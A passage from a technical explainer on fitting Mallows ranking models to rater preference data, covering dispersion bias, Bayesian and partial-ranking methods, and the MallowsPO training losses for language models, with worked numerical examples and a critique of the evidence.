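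More raters can also make the calculation easier. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) gives an algorithm that finds the maximum-likelihood centre in polynomial time, with high probability, when the rankings are drawn from a Mallows model. The exponent of $n$ in its running time falls as the number of rankings or $\lambda$ rises. Braverman and Mossel also prove that the centre it finds is close to the true one. Their result is consistent with the hardness results, which concern the worst possible data.

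### Why a few raters seem to agree too much

Tang proves that the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\lambda$ is too high on average for any number of raters. A higher $\lambda$ means a lower $\phi$, so the fitted model overstates how much raters agree. The theorem is less informative than it sounds because there is always some chance that all the raters report the same ranking. The estimate of $\phi$ is then zero and the estimate of $\lambda$ is infinite, which makes the average estimate of $\lambda$ infinite too. The proof is more useful because it identifies two causes of the bias.

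The estimate of $\lambda$ is biased upward partly because the curve that converts a mean distance into $\lambda$ is convex. An observed mean distance slightly below the true one raises the estimate by more than an equal error in the other direction lowers it. This bias would exist even if the true centre were known.

The other cause is that the same rankings determine both the centre and the distances from it. The Kemeny ranking is by definition at least as close to the data as the true centre. Suppose three raters rank four answers and the true $\phi$ is 0.5. Their mean distance from the true centre is 1.64 on average, but from the fitted centre it is only about 1.2, which corresponds to $\phi\approx0.37$. With a single rater, the fitted centre is that rater's own ranking, so the distance and the estimated $\phi$ are both zero.

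Collecting more prompts does not remove this second bias, because each new prompt adds another centre to estimate. If a developer fits a separate centre to three rankings on each of 10,000 prompts and estimates one $\phi$ for all of them, the result will be very close to 0.37, with a misleadingly small margin of error. The developer can instead choose the $\phi$ whose expected distance between two raters' rankings matches the average observed across prompts. This expected distance does not depend on the centre; for four answers at $\phi=0.5$, it is 2.33. However, if some prompts produce much more disagreement than others, using one $\phi$ for all of them is still wrong.

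*Optimal Learning of Mallows Block Model* claims that one ranking is enough to estimate the dispersion, but this result does not apply to annotation, where the centre is unknown and lists are short. The paper credits the result for the ordinary Mallows model to Sumit Mukherjee, whose proof, according to Tang, assumes a known centre. The list must also be long, so that one ranking contains many separate signs of how far the rater strays from the centre.

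### Bayesian fitting

Maximum likelihood gives one centre and one dispersion, even when others fit nearly as well. A Bayesian fit gives every combination a probability. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood:

$$P(\mu_0,\phi\mid\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m)\ \propto\ p(\mu_0)\,p(\phi)\,\frac{\phi^{\,D(\mu_0)}}{Z(\phi)^m}.$$

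Bayesian fitting gives a posterior distribution over the central ranking and the dispersion. Vitelli and colleagues give all central rankings the same prior probability. For the dispersion, they write $\phi=e^{-\alpha/n}$ and give $\alpha$ an exponential prior that is nearly flat over the values their data support. A researcher who expects a particular order could instead use a Mallows distribution around it as the prior for the central ranking, which has the same effect as adding an imaginary rater who reports that order.

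With three answers, one can compute the posterior directly by integrating over $\phi$ for each of the six possible centres. Vitelli and colleagues' priors, with a rate of 0.1 for $\alpha$, give the following probabilities for each answer's position in the ten raters' central ranking:

| Answer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.938 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.054 | 0.893 | 0.054 |
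| C | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.938 |

The centre A≻B≻C has a posterior probability of 0.89, and all the centres with A above B have a total posterior probability of 0.94. The 0.94 is the probability that the central ranking places A above B, not the proportion of raters who prefer A to B, which is seven out of ten.

The dispersion is much less certain. With 95% probability, $\phi$ lies between about 0.16 and 0.87, a range from near consensus to nearly random rankings. Ten raters are enough here to identify the likely order but not to measure how strongly people agree on it. With so few raters per prompt, differences in fitted dispersion between prompts would mostly be noise.

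Direct calculation is feasible for nine answers too, but not for 50. For long lists, Vitelli and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which wanders among possible parameter values and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Each round has two steps:

1. The algorithm proposes a new central ranking. It picks an answer at random and moves it up or down by a random number of places, up to a set limit, and the answers in between shift by one place to make room. If the proposal fits better, the algorithm usually accepts it. If it fits worse, the algorithm accepts it with a probability of about $\phi^{\text{increase in total distance}}$. An adjustment allows for moves that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other.
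2. It proposes a random change to $\alpha$ and accepts or rejects it by comparing the posterior probabilities in the same way.

If the current centre for the ten raters is A≻B≻C with $\phi=0.37$ and the algorithm proposes B≻A≻C, the total distance would rise from 7 to 11. The algorithm would therefore accept with probability $0.37^4$, or about 0.02. It would always accept a move back. The early rounds depend on the starting point, so they are discarded. The share of the remaining rounds in which an answer holds a given position estimates the corresponding probability in a table like the one above.

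Vitelli and colleagues tested the method on simulated rankings, using the footrule distance. A run of a million rounds took between 24 seconds and three and a half minutes on a laptop. With 20 items, changing the rate of the prior for $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10 barely changed the results, except in a test with only 20 raters who agreed weakly, where the strongest prior pulled the estimate of $\alpha$ down. With three raters per prompt, the prior will therefore probably matter, so it helps to report results under more than one.

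The R package BayesMallows implements the method. *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)* (2025), a study of how several diseases develop together in a patient, reports that in preliminary tests with only two to four partial rankings, such methods produced central rankings that varied greatly between runs on the same data. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, was about 0.1 across these runs, compared with over 0.9 for Bradley–Terry. The study therefore took its central ranking from Bradley–Terry and set the dispersion by hand.

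However, stable output can still be inaccurate, since Bradley–Terry can return the same order on every run even when the data barely favour it over the alternatives. The variation between Mallows runs may mean that the algorithm did not run for long enough, or that many centres were almost equally probable and a different one had the highest estimated probability each time. In the second case, the variation fairly reflects the data, and reporting only one centre is a mistake. For short lists of AI answers, computing the whole posterior directly removes the problem of short runs and shows when many centres are almost equally probable.

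Fitting the model is slow for larger problems, so *Pseudo-Mallows for Efficient Probabilistic Preference Learning* (2022) replaces the exact posterior with an approximation that is faster to compute.

### Checking the fit

A fitted model can be the best of its family and still describe the raters badly. The mean distance can't reveal this, because fitting makes the predicted and observed means equal. One has to look at how the distances are distributed. For the ten raters, the comparison is:

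| Distance from A≻B≻C | Raters observed | Raters predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.83 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.59 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 |

Ten rankings are too few to reject the model. They include one complete reversal where the model predicts 0.25, but under the model the chance of at least one in ten rankings is 22%, and the chance of none at distance 2 is 24%. If 1,000 raters had answered in the same proportions, there would be 100 complete reversals where the model predicts 25. Chance could not explain that difference, and the likely explanation would be a second group of raters with a different central ranking.

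Comparing predicted and observed pairwise shares is another way to check the fit. The fitted model predicts that 73% of raters put A above B, 84% put A above C, and 73% put B above C. The observed shares are 70%, 90% and 70%. With ten raters, these differences are weak evidence of a poor fit. In larger samples, they can show which answers the model fits poorly, such as near-identical ones that split raters about evenly.

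To judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, one can simulate many groups of raters from the fitted model and refit the centre and dispersion to each group. Observed distances are biased downward because they are measured from a fitted centre, and refitting gives the simulated distances the same bias. Three rankings per prompt are too few for a useful test of any single prompt, but a developer can compare the observed and simulated distances summed over all prompts.

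Even when the model fits the observed distances and pairwise shares, it can fail to capture which answers raters group together. Tang applies a related model to the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election, which had five candidates and 15,449 ballots, 5,738 of them complete. The fitted central order is candidates 3, 1, 5, 4 and 2. Persi Diaconis had earlier found that voters tended to choose candidates 1 and 3 together, or 4 and 5 together, with candidate 2 in between. A single central order cannot represent these two camps, however many ballots there are. A simple test is to count how often each pair of answers takes the top two places and compare the counts with the model's predictions.

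## Fitting the model to pairs, best choices and top-k lists

More than 60% of the ballots in that election were incomplete, and most preference data on AI answers are incomplete too. As noted at the start, the likelihood of a partial report $R$ is the sum of the probabilities of the complete rankings that agree with it, a set written $\Omega(R)$:

$$P(R)=\sum_{\mu\in\Omega(R)}\frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu,\mu_0)}}{Z}.$$

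In the running example, with the Kendall distance and $\phi=0.5$, this gives:

| Report | Complete rankings that agree, out of 24 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A≻B | 12 | 0.667 |
| A≻D | 12 | 0.838 |
| A is the best of the four | 6 | 0.533 |
| B first, A second | 2 | 0.152 |

There is a shortcut when the rater sorts the answers into tiers, where every answer in a higher tier beats every answer in a lower one and the order within a tier is open. Let $n_1,\dots,n_q$ be the sizes of the tiers and $Z_m$ the normalising constant for $m$ answers. Let $\delta$ be the number of pairs from different tiers that the report orders differently from the central ranking. All the rankings that agree with the report share these $\delta$ reversals, and the answers within each tier can take any order, so

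$$P(R)=\phi^{\,\delta}\,\frac{Z_{n_1}Z_{n_2}\cdots Z_{n_q}}{Z_n}.$$

Lu and Boutilier take this formula from Guy Lebanon and Yi Mao. It covers best choices and top-$k$ lists drawn from all the answers. The list "B first, A second" has tiers of one, one and two answers and reverses one pair between tiers, so its probability is $0.5\times1.5/4.922=0.152$.

The formula can also handle ties, which OpenAI's raters could report by putting answers in the same slot. If a rater puts B first, ties A and C, and puts D last, the middle tier has two answers and the probability is again 0.152. This assumes the rater has an order for A and C but didn't report it. Lu and Boutilier treat equal ratings the same way. The drawback is that this ignores the evidence a tie gives that two answers are close. If 90 raters tie A and C and ten prefer A, only those ten count as evidence about this pair.

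All these likelihoods assume that a rater's ranking doesn't affect which comparisons the rater reports. Lu and Boutilier assume that every pair is equally likely to be reported, and acknowledge that this is not always realistic. The assumption is clearly false when a researcher keeps only the best and worst of several answers, as many academic studies do. In the running example, if those two answers are A and D, A is the better one with probability 0.970, compared with 0.838 if A and D were picked at random. A researcher who ignores the selection will therefore overestimate how much raters agree.

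### Filling in the missing preferences

No such shortcut exists for arbitrary sets of pairs, such as B≻A and D≻C from the same rater. Even counting the complete rankings that agree with a set of pairs is #P-complete, so no known method does it in polynomial time in every case. A computer can list all the rankings of nine answers, but not of 50. Lu and Boutilier developed the first algorithms for fitting Mallows models to arbitrary pairs. The algorithms fill in each rater's missing preferences at random, using probabilities based on the model, then fit the model to the completed rankings.

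The sampler first adds every pair that the reported ones imply, so D≻A and A≻B also give D≻B. It then inserts the answers one at a time in their central order, with the usual weights, but only in places that no reported pair rules out. Suppose a rater reports D≻A. A, B and C go in as usual, and A is first among them with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and third with probability 1/7. D must then go somewhere above A.

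Every ranking produced this way agrees with the report, but the proportions are wrong. D≻A is evidence that the rater dislikes A, but the sampler uses it only after placing A. As a result, A is ahead of both B and C in 57% of the samples, when the correct figure is 24%. The sampler draws a ranking with probability $\phi^{d}/W$, where $W$ is calculated by adding up the weights of the places open to each answer when it joins, then multiplying these totals together. The correct probability is proportional to $\phi^{d}$, so weighting each sample by $W$ corrects the proportions. In the example, only D's total varies. It is 0.125 if A is first among A, B and C, 0.375 if A is second and 0.875 if A is third.

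Lu and Boutilier apply the correction with the Metropolis algorithm. The sampler proposes a new ranking, which replaces the current one with probability $W_{\text{new}}/W_{\text{current}}$, or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. A move from a ranking with A third to one with A first is therefore accepted one time in seven. For tiers, $W$ is always the same, so the sampler needs no correction. Uncorrected samples can be badly wrong in the worst case, but Lu and Boutilier report that the ones in their experiments were very close to correct.

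The corrected samples also predict preferences that the rater did not report. The probability that this rater prefers B to A rises from 0.333 to 0.647 after the rater reports D≻A.

To estimate the model's parameters, Lu and Boutilier use expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. With the current central ranking and dispersion, sample complete rankings for every rater that agree with the rater's report.
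2. Fit the model to these rankings as if raters had reported them. The new centre is their Kemeny ranking, and the new $\phi$ matches their mean distance from it.

Suppose 100 raters compare only A and D, and 70 prefer A. For simplicity, assume the centre is known to be A≻B≻C≻D, and start from $\phi=0.5$. The completed rankings have an average distance from the centre of 1.24 for raters who prefer A and 3.69 for those who prefer D, or 1.98 overall. The model has this mean distance when $\phi$ is 0.61, so that is the new estimate. Repeating the steps raises $\phi$ to about 0.70, where the model predicts that 70% of raters prefer A. When the centre is also unknown, the procedure can stop at a local optimum, so several starting points should be tried.

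Lu and Boutilier used the method on datasets with hundreds of items and thousands of users. Stoyanovich, Ilijasic and Ping, in *Workload-Driven Learning of Mallows Mixtures with Pairwise Preference Data*, later worked on improving such methods for large samples. Preference datasets for language models, by contrast, typically have thousands of prompts and very few reports on each. If a prompt has only one reported pair, A≻B, any centre with A above B fits perfectly as $\phi$ approaches 0. No algorithm can estimate a prompt's dispersion from one comparison, so it has to be estimated from other prompts or another source.

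Bayesian data augmentation also fills in the missing preferences, but treats them as unknowns alongside the centre and dispersion. Each round updates every rater's complete ranking, keeping it consistent with the preferences they reported, and then updates the centre and dispersion as for complete data. Vitelli and colleagues extend their Bayesian method to incomplete preferences. They point out that Lu and Boutilier's method works only with the Kendall distance and gives a single best estimate of the centre, without a measure of its uncertainty. That uncertainty is likely to be large when each rater has compared only one or two pairs.

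In 2018, Flavio Chierichetti and colleagues proposed a Mallows model for top-$k$ lists that doesn't use complete rankings. The centre is a top-$k$ list, and the probability of any other list falls with its distance from the centre. The distance must therefore compare lists that may contain different answers. If the central list is A, B and a rater reports C, D, the rater has given no order for A and B, so the distance needs a rule for how much such a pair counts. The model suits raters who never considered the order of the answers they left out. But it assigns no probabilities to complete rankings, so a developer can't use it to combine top-2 lists with other raters' comparisons of C and D.

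### Choosing which pair to ask about

A developer who can still collect data can choose each comparison based on the results so far. To find the best answer, Busa-Fekete and colleagues' algorithm picks two answers at random and asks one rater after another to compare them, until a confidence interval for the share preferring the first no longer includes one half. The winner is then compared with another answer in the same way, until none is left. To find the whole central ranking, the algorithm sorts the answers with merge sort and uses the same procedure to settle each comparison. It can then estimate the dispersion from two neighbours in that ranking, because a rater prefers the higher-ranked one with probability $p=1/(1+\phi)$, so $\phi=1/p-1$.

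With $n$ answers and an allowed error probability of $\epsilon$, the number of comparisons needed to find the best answer is at most of the order of

$$\frac{n}{\rho^2}\log\frac{n}{\epsilon\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}.$$

Raising $\phi$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers $\rho$ from 1/3 to 1/9, which makes the first factor nine times as large. In simulations with ten items, the algorithm needed about a tenth as many comparisons as two algorithms that don't assume a Mallows model. For finding the whole order, choosing comparisons this way worked better than maximum likelihood on randomly chosen pairs when $\phi$ was low, but not when it was high.

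The number of comparisons required is still large for annotation. With four answers, $\phi=0.5$ and an error probability of 5%, the stopping rule requires about 310 comparisons of A and B, or 62 of A and D, if raters split exactly as the model predicts. By comparison, 39 complete rankings are enough to recover the entire order with 95% probability. The stopping rule requires more data because it must work when $\phi$ is unknown and remain valid whenever the duel ends. If two answers are equally good, the duel will probably never end. The Mallows model rules out such ties, but they can occur among real answers. The method is therefore better suited to comparing a few language models across many raters than to ranking the answers to each prompt.

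### A distance that makes choices simple

Under the Kendall distance, the probability that a rater picks A from A, C and D depends on B, even though the rater never sees B. For longer lists, computing such probabilities requires a fairly elaborate algorithm. *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (Feng and Tang, 2022) avoids this by replacing the Kendall distance with the reverse major index. *Beyond Pairwise*, a later paper by the same two researchers, uses this distance to train language models.

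The index looks only at neighbours in the rater's ranking. If $y_i$ is the answer in $i$-th place, then

$$d_R(\mu,\mu_0)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(n-i)\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[\mu_0(y_i)>\mu_0(y_{i+1})\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For C≻A≻D≻B, putting C directly above A adds 3 and putting D directly above B adds 1, so the distance is 4, compared with a Kendall distance of 3. The index is not symmetric, since the distance is only 2 if the two rankings swap roles. Its maximum and normalising constant are the same as for the Kendall distance.

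A rater who follows this model builds a ranking from the top. The first choice works as it does under the Kendall distance, where each better answer the rater passes over multiplies the weight by $\phi$. For the next choice, the rater continues down the central ranking from the answer just chosen and returns to the top after reaching the bottom. Each remaining answer the rater passes over again multiplies the weight by $\phi$.

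With three answers and $\phi=0.5$, the rater picks A first with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. After picking B, the rater considers C before A, so A comes second with probability only 1/3. A therefore beats C with probability $\tfrac47+\tfrac27\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac23$. Under the Kendall distance, A would come second after B with probability 2/3, and A would beat C with probability 0.762.

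Feng and Tang prove that this generalises. If a rater sees any $m$ of the answers, then

$$P(\text{rater chooses the } i\text{-th best of } m)=\frac{\phi^{\,i-1}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{m-1}}.$$

Answers that the rater does not see have no effect. With two answers, the better one wins with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, which is 0.667 in the running example, however far apart the two are in the central ranking.

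For a top-$k$ list $y_1\succ\dots\succ y_k$ from $m$ answers, the probability is

$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_k)=\phi^{\,e}\,\frac{Z_{m-k}}{Z_m},\qquad e=\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}(m-i)\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[\mu_0(y_i)>\mu_0(y_{i+1})\big]+u,$$

where $u$ is the number of answers that the rater saw but left off the list and that the central ranking places above $y_k$. With $k=1$, this is the formula for a single choice. The two distances compare as follows in the running example:

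| Event | Kendall | Reverse major index |
|---|---|---|
| A is the best of all four | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| A≻B | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A≻C | 0.762 | 0.667 |
| A≻D | 0.838 | 0.667 |
| A is the best of A, C and D | 0.686 | 0.571 |
| B first, A second | 0.152 | 0.038 |
| B first, C second | 0.076 | 0.152 |
| A comes last of all four | 0.067 | 0.181 |

Feng and Tang argue that the index suits human preferences because it gives more weight to disagreements near the top. But the last three rows are hard to believe of real raters. Someone who mistakes the second-best answer for the best would normally put the true best second, but the model makes that the least likely second choice. It also predicts that 18% of raters put the best answer last. These results arise because the model returns to the top of the ranking only after reaching the bottom, which also makes the choice formula so simple. They don't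 matter when each rater reports only one choice, but they count against the model for longer lists.

The simple formula makes fitting easier. With single choices, the best central ranking is the one that places the fewest offered answers above the chosen ones, summed over all raters. Finding it is the same kind of optimisation as finding a Kemeny ranking, except that the pairwise counts record how often a rater chose one answer when the other was also available. For top-$k$ lists, the counts are weighted. If a rater sees A to E and reports C≻A≻B, the preference for C over A counts four times and the preference for A over B counts three times. The preferences for B over D and over E count once each, and the preference for C over B does not count. Feng and Tang prove that, with single choices, the estimates converge to the true centre and dispersion if every pair of answers keeps appearing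 together in the offered sets.

They tested the model on 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten types of sushi, using the rankings to work out what each person would choose from various sets. After training on a few large sets, the model generally predicted choices from other sets better than Plackett–Luce or an ordinary Mallows model. But they fitted the Mallows model with a heuristic that can return very different results from the same data, so its poor performance is weak evidence against the Kendall distance. The new model produced the same central ranking from top-1, top-2 and top-3 lists. This is reassuring about the order, but they did not compare how well different models predict the lists.

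### Contradictory answers and split rankings

A rater who compares pairs one at a time may report A≻B, B≻C and C≻A. No complete ranking agrees with all three, so the likelihood of these reports is zero for every centre and dispersion. Lu and Boutilier assume that such cycles do not occur and leave noisy reports to future research.

One solution is to treat each comparison as a fresh judgement that is wrong with probability $p=\phi/(1+\phi)$. This is Mallows's judge without the rule that discards cycles, and it gives the same pair probabilities as the reverse major index. At $\phi=0.5$, such a rater produces a cycle among three answers 22% of the time. Another is to assume that the rater has a consistent ranking but misreports each comparison with a small probability $\varepsilon$. If a ranking $\mu$ contradicts $c(\mu)$ of the rater's $b$ comparisons, then

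$$P(R)=\sum_{\mu}P(\mu)\,\varepsilon^{\,c(\mu)}(1-\varepsilon)^{\,b-c(\mu)}.$$

The second approach separates careless judgments from unusual tastes, but it needs several comparisons per rater. Cycles can't arise when raters sort outputs into slots, as OpenAI's raters did.

Developers often do the reverse and split a complete ranking into pairs that they treat as independent. This makes the data look more informative than they are and can bias the estimate of the dispersion. Suppose complete rankings follow the Mallows model with the Kendall distance and $\phi=0.5$, and a researcher splits them into pairs and fits the same error rate to every pair. On average 27% of the pairs contradict the central ranking, so the estimate of $\phi$ will be close to 0.38, however many rankings there are. The estimate is too low because complete rankings reverse answers that are far apart in the central ranking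 less often than separate comparisons do. Using the correct Kendall probability for each pair removes this bias, but treating the pairs as independent still overstates the amount of data.

Splitting rankings into pairs also hides which pairs came from the same rater. If half of raters prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, we can't tell from those shares whether the same people hold both preferences, which matters for detecting groups of raters.

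Tang and Feng provide some evidence that splitting lists into pairs also harms a trained language model. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on top-2 lists with two score-based methods. One used DPO on all the pairs that each list implied, and the other used the probability of the whole list, as in Plackett–Luce. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred the DPO version's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model 29.6% of the time and the whole-list version's 35.8% of the time. The lists came from an automatic scorer, so the experiment does not show whether the gain would be as large with human rankings.

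## Training a language model with a Mallows likelihood

Fitting a central ranking to every prompt is impractical when each prompt has only one or two verdicts. It is also unnecessary for training a language model, because the aim is a policy that gives good answers. MallowsPO (Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy itself to supply the central ranking, much as DPO uses it to supply the rewards. The method learns from pairs, and Tang and Feng later extended the idea to best choices and top-$k$ lists.

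### Ranks in place of rewards

Chen and colleagues set the reward of an answer to its negative central rank, $-\mu_0(y\mid x)$, so first place is worth −1, second place −2, and so on. DPO's formula for the best policy then becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{C(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\mu_0(y\mid x)/\beta}.$$

As in DPO, $C(x)$ cancels when we solve for the ranks of two answers to the same prompt and compare them. With $h_\theta$ again standing for $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio of the policy under training, the preferred answer $y_w$ is ahead of the rejected answer $y_l$ by

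$$s=\mu_0(y_l\mid x)-\mu_0(y_w\mid x)=h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)$$

places. Any formula that turns a gap of $s$ places into the probability of a verdict now gives a training loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability.

A gap of one place requires a large change in the policy. At $\beta=0.1$, A's probability has to rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to B's. Because the probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens (words or parts of words), a rise of about 5% per token over 200 tokens is enough. At $\beta=0.01$, which worked best in one of the experiments below, the rise would have to be about 65% per token. Most gaps that arise in training are therefore probably fractions of a place, although no real ranking contains such fractions. In the earlier DPO example, where training doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, A is 0.14 places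 ahead.

### The Spearman version

The simpler of the two MallowsPO losses uses the Spearman distance. This model arises from a judge whose odds of a wrong verdict are $\phi^{2s}$ for answers $s$ places apart, so the judge is right with probability $1/(1+\phi^{2s})=\sigma(-2s\log\phi)$. Substituting the policy's gap for $s$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-2\log\phi(x)\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

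This is the DPO loss with the margin, the difference between the two implied rewards, multiplied by $-2\log\phi(x)$. The factor is 1.39 at $\phi=0.5$ and 0.21 at $\phi=0.9$. At $\phi=0.607$ it is 1, and the loss is the same as DPO's. If the margin is 0.14 in favor of A, the implied probability of A≻B is 0.548 at $\phi=0.5$, 0.507 at $\phi=0.9$, and 0.535 in DPO.

Chen and colleagues describe the factor as giving more weight to prompts on which people agree. This is true at the start of training, when every margin is zero and the size of each step is proportional to the factor, but the effect can reverse later. Chen and colleagues prove that multiplying the margin by the factor is equivalent to giving each prompt its own $\beta$, since $h_\theta$ already contains $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Suppose that two thirds of raters prefer A to B on each of two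 prompts, one with $\phi=0.5$ and one with $\phi=0.9$, and that $\beta=0.1$. The loss is smallest when the implied probability is also two thirds. To reach it, the log-probability ratio of A has to exceed B's by 5 on the first prompt and by 33 on the second, so the policy moves much further on the prompt where $\phi$ implies less agreement.

This loss keeps little of the ranking model. A central ranking spaces the answers evenly, at whole-number ranks, but the policy can produce any margins, including fractional ones, and nothing in the loss pushes them towards whole numbers. The result is a Bradley–Terry model with a separate $\beta$ for each prompt, so any advantage over DPO has to come from the choice of $\phi(x)$.

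### The Kendall version and its jump at zero

For the Kendall distance, Chen and colleagues use the probability that two answers keep their central order in a complete ranking:

$$g(s)=\frac{s+1}{1-\phi^{s+1}}-\frac{s}{1-\phi^{s}}\quad(s>0),\qquad g(s)=1-g(-s)\quad(s<0).$$

The Spearman version therefore treats a pair as a direct comparison, and the Kendall version treats it as part of a complete ranking.

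The derivation of this formula covers only whole numbers, because two answers in a ranking are always at least one place apart. If we put in real numbers anyway and let the gap shrink to zero, the probability does not approach one half. It approaches

$$\frac{1}{1-\phi}+\frac{1}{\log\phi},$$

which is 0.557 at $\phi=0.5$. From the other side it approaches 0.443, so the function jumps at zero. The jump is larger for small dispersions. At $\phi=0.05$, a value that Chen and colleagues use in one experiment, it goes from 0.281 to 0.719.

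Training starts at this jump because the policy is initially identical to the reference, so every gap is zero. Gradient methods adjust the policy using the slope of the loss, but the slope on either side of the jump doesn't reflect the drop in loss from crossing it.

An appendix to the MallowsPO paper acknowledges the discontinuity and offers two smooth replacements:

- The first is the logistic function $\sigma(-s\log\phi)$, which agrees with the Kendall formula at a gap of one place. At two and three places it gives 0.800 and 0.889 for $\phi=0.5$, instead of 0.762 and 0.838. These are the Plackett–Luce probabilities for strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so this replacement turns the Kendall model back into a score-based one.
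- The second is a polynomial, $a_0+a_1s+a_3s^3$, which they fit to $g$ on an interval around zero. The interval runs from −0.1 to 0.1, or from $2\log\phi$ to $-2\log\phi$ (−1.39 to 1.39 at $\phi=0.5$).

Chen and colleagues point out that with the logistic replacement, the Kendall loss is the Spearman loss with $\beta$ halved. In describing their experiments, they do not say which replacement they used. If they used the logistic one, any systematic difference between the two versions below comes from $\beta$, not from the choice of distance.

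### Estimating dispersion from the model's own uncertainty

Both versions need a value of $\phi(x)$ for every prompt, which a single verdict cannot provide. Chen and colleagues take it from the language model instead. They use Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one outcome is certain and $\log n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. Their proxy is

$$-\log\phi(x)\approx-\phi^*\log\frac{H(\pi(\cdot\mid x))}{\log n},$$

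where $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers to the prompt and $\phi^*$ is a positive constant.

The entropy over all possible answers is infeasible to compute, so they take the entropy of the model's next-token prediction at each position in the two recorded answers. They average these entropies over both answers and divide by $\log k$, where $k$ is the model's vocabulary size. This requires no extra training, because the model already computes these predictions.

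Finally, they choose $\phi^*$ so that the factor has a mean of 1 over the dataset. Suppose that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so $\log k=10.8$, and that three prompts have average entropies of 0.5, 1 and 2:

| Average entropy per token | $-\log(\text{entropy}/\log k)$ | Factor after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.07 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 2.38 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.71 |

Doubling the model's uncertainty changes the margin by less than a third. Almost all the factors were between 0.8 and 1.2 in a dataset of film reviews, but they varied more in Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness.

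The scaling makes the comparison with DPO fairer and leaves no constant to tune, but it discards the overall level of agreement. In the Spearman loss, the typical prompt gets a factor of 1, which corresponds to $\phi=0.607$, no matter how much the dataset's raters agree.

A more serious problem is that uncertainty about the next word is different from disagreement between raters. Some of the paper's examples are plausible, such as treating a question about why western society idolises youth as a high-dispersion prompt and a question about which city the Summer Palace is in as a low-dispersion one. But the high-dispersion list also includes the question of why cartoon characters have only four fingers, a factual question whose answer can be worded in many ways. The low-dispersion list includes a user's closing "Thank you for this information." The model can predict its reply with confidence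 because such replies are formulaic, but raters have little reason to prefer one polite formula to another. In general, when a model is almost certain of its words, two answers it generates will often be nearly the same, and raters will split about evenly between them, yet the proxy treats the prompt as one of strong agreement.

The theoretical argument for the proxy is weak too. Chen and colleagues argue that as $\phi$ approaches zero, raters always follow the central ranking, so the next-token distribution collapses to a single choice. This does not follow, because raters can all agree on A≻B≻C≻D while the model is still unsure which answer to give. The optimal policy in their derivation contains the central ranking, $\beta$ and the reference policy, but not $\phi$, so its entropy does not depend on how much raters disagree.

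They also checked the proxy in a simulation. They drew rankings from a Mallows model, recorded the top item of each as the winner and the bottom item as the loser, and applied the formula to the entropy of the winners and losers. The result closely matched the true dispersion. This makes sense because the entropy of first places falls as dispersion falls. It is 82% of the maximum in the running example and only 26% at $\phi=0.1$. But the simulation used the entropy of many raters' choices, so it does not show that the entropy of a language model's tokens tracks the entropy of those choices. One could test this with OpenAssistant's data by comparing the proxy for each message with how closely the volunteers who ranked its replies agreed.

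The calculation also has a smaller inconsistency. It uses the two recorded answers, so two pairs of answers to the same prompt get different factors, although $\phi(x)$ is supposed to depend only on the prompt.

### What MallowsPO gained over DPO

The first experiment uses no language model. Five options give random rewards, and each method learns from 16 comparisons between them. With $\phi$ set to 0.05 by hand, the Kendall version got more reward than DPO at the same distance from the reference policy. DPO tended to put all its probability on one option, while the Kendall version kept some on several good ones. Spreading probability was sensible because two options tied for the highest average reward. The result supports the shape of the Kendall loss, at least in its smoothed form, but the experiment doesn't test the entropy proxy.

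Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews. The Spearman version performed about as well as DPO, as expected when almost all the factors are close to 1. The Kendall version reached the same accuracy while departing less from the reference policy.

For dialogue, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogues and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a DPO-trained version. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and ties counted as half a win. Two of the three test sets contain types of question that the training data did not cover:

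| Test prompts | $\beta$ | Spearman version's win rate | Kendall version's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 0.1 | 57.7% | 53.3% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 0.5 | 50.7% | 54.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.1 | 54.4% | 55.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.5 | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.1 | 53.3% | 54.3% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.5 | 56.0% | 56.7% |

The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. Values such as 57.67% and 50.67% would fit samples of about 300 prompts, which would give a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If so, most of the individual results would be compatible with no difference. All 12 are above 50%, which is better evidence, though they come from only four MallowsPO models and two DPO models. The paper also claims a larger advantage on unfamiliar questions, but the averages are close, at 55.8% on the two unfamiliar sets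 and 54.0% on the familiar one.

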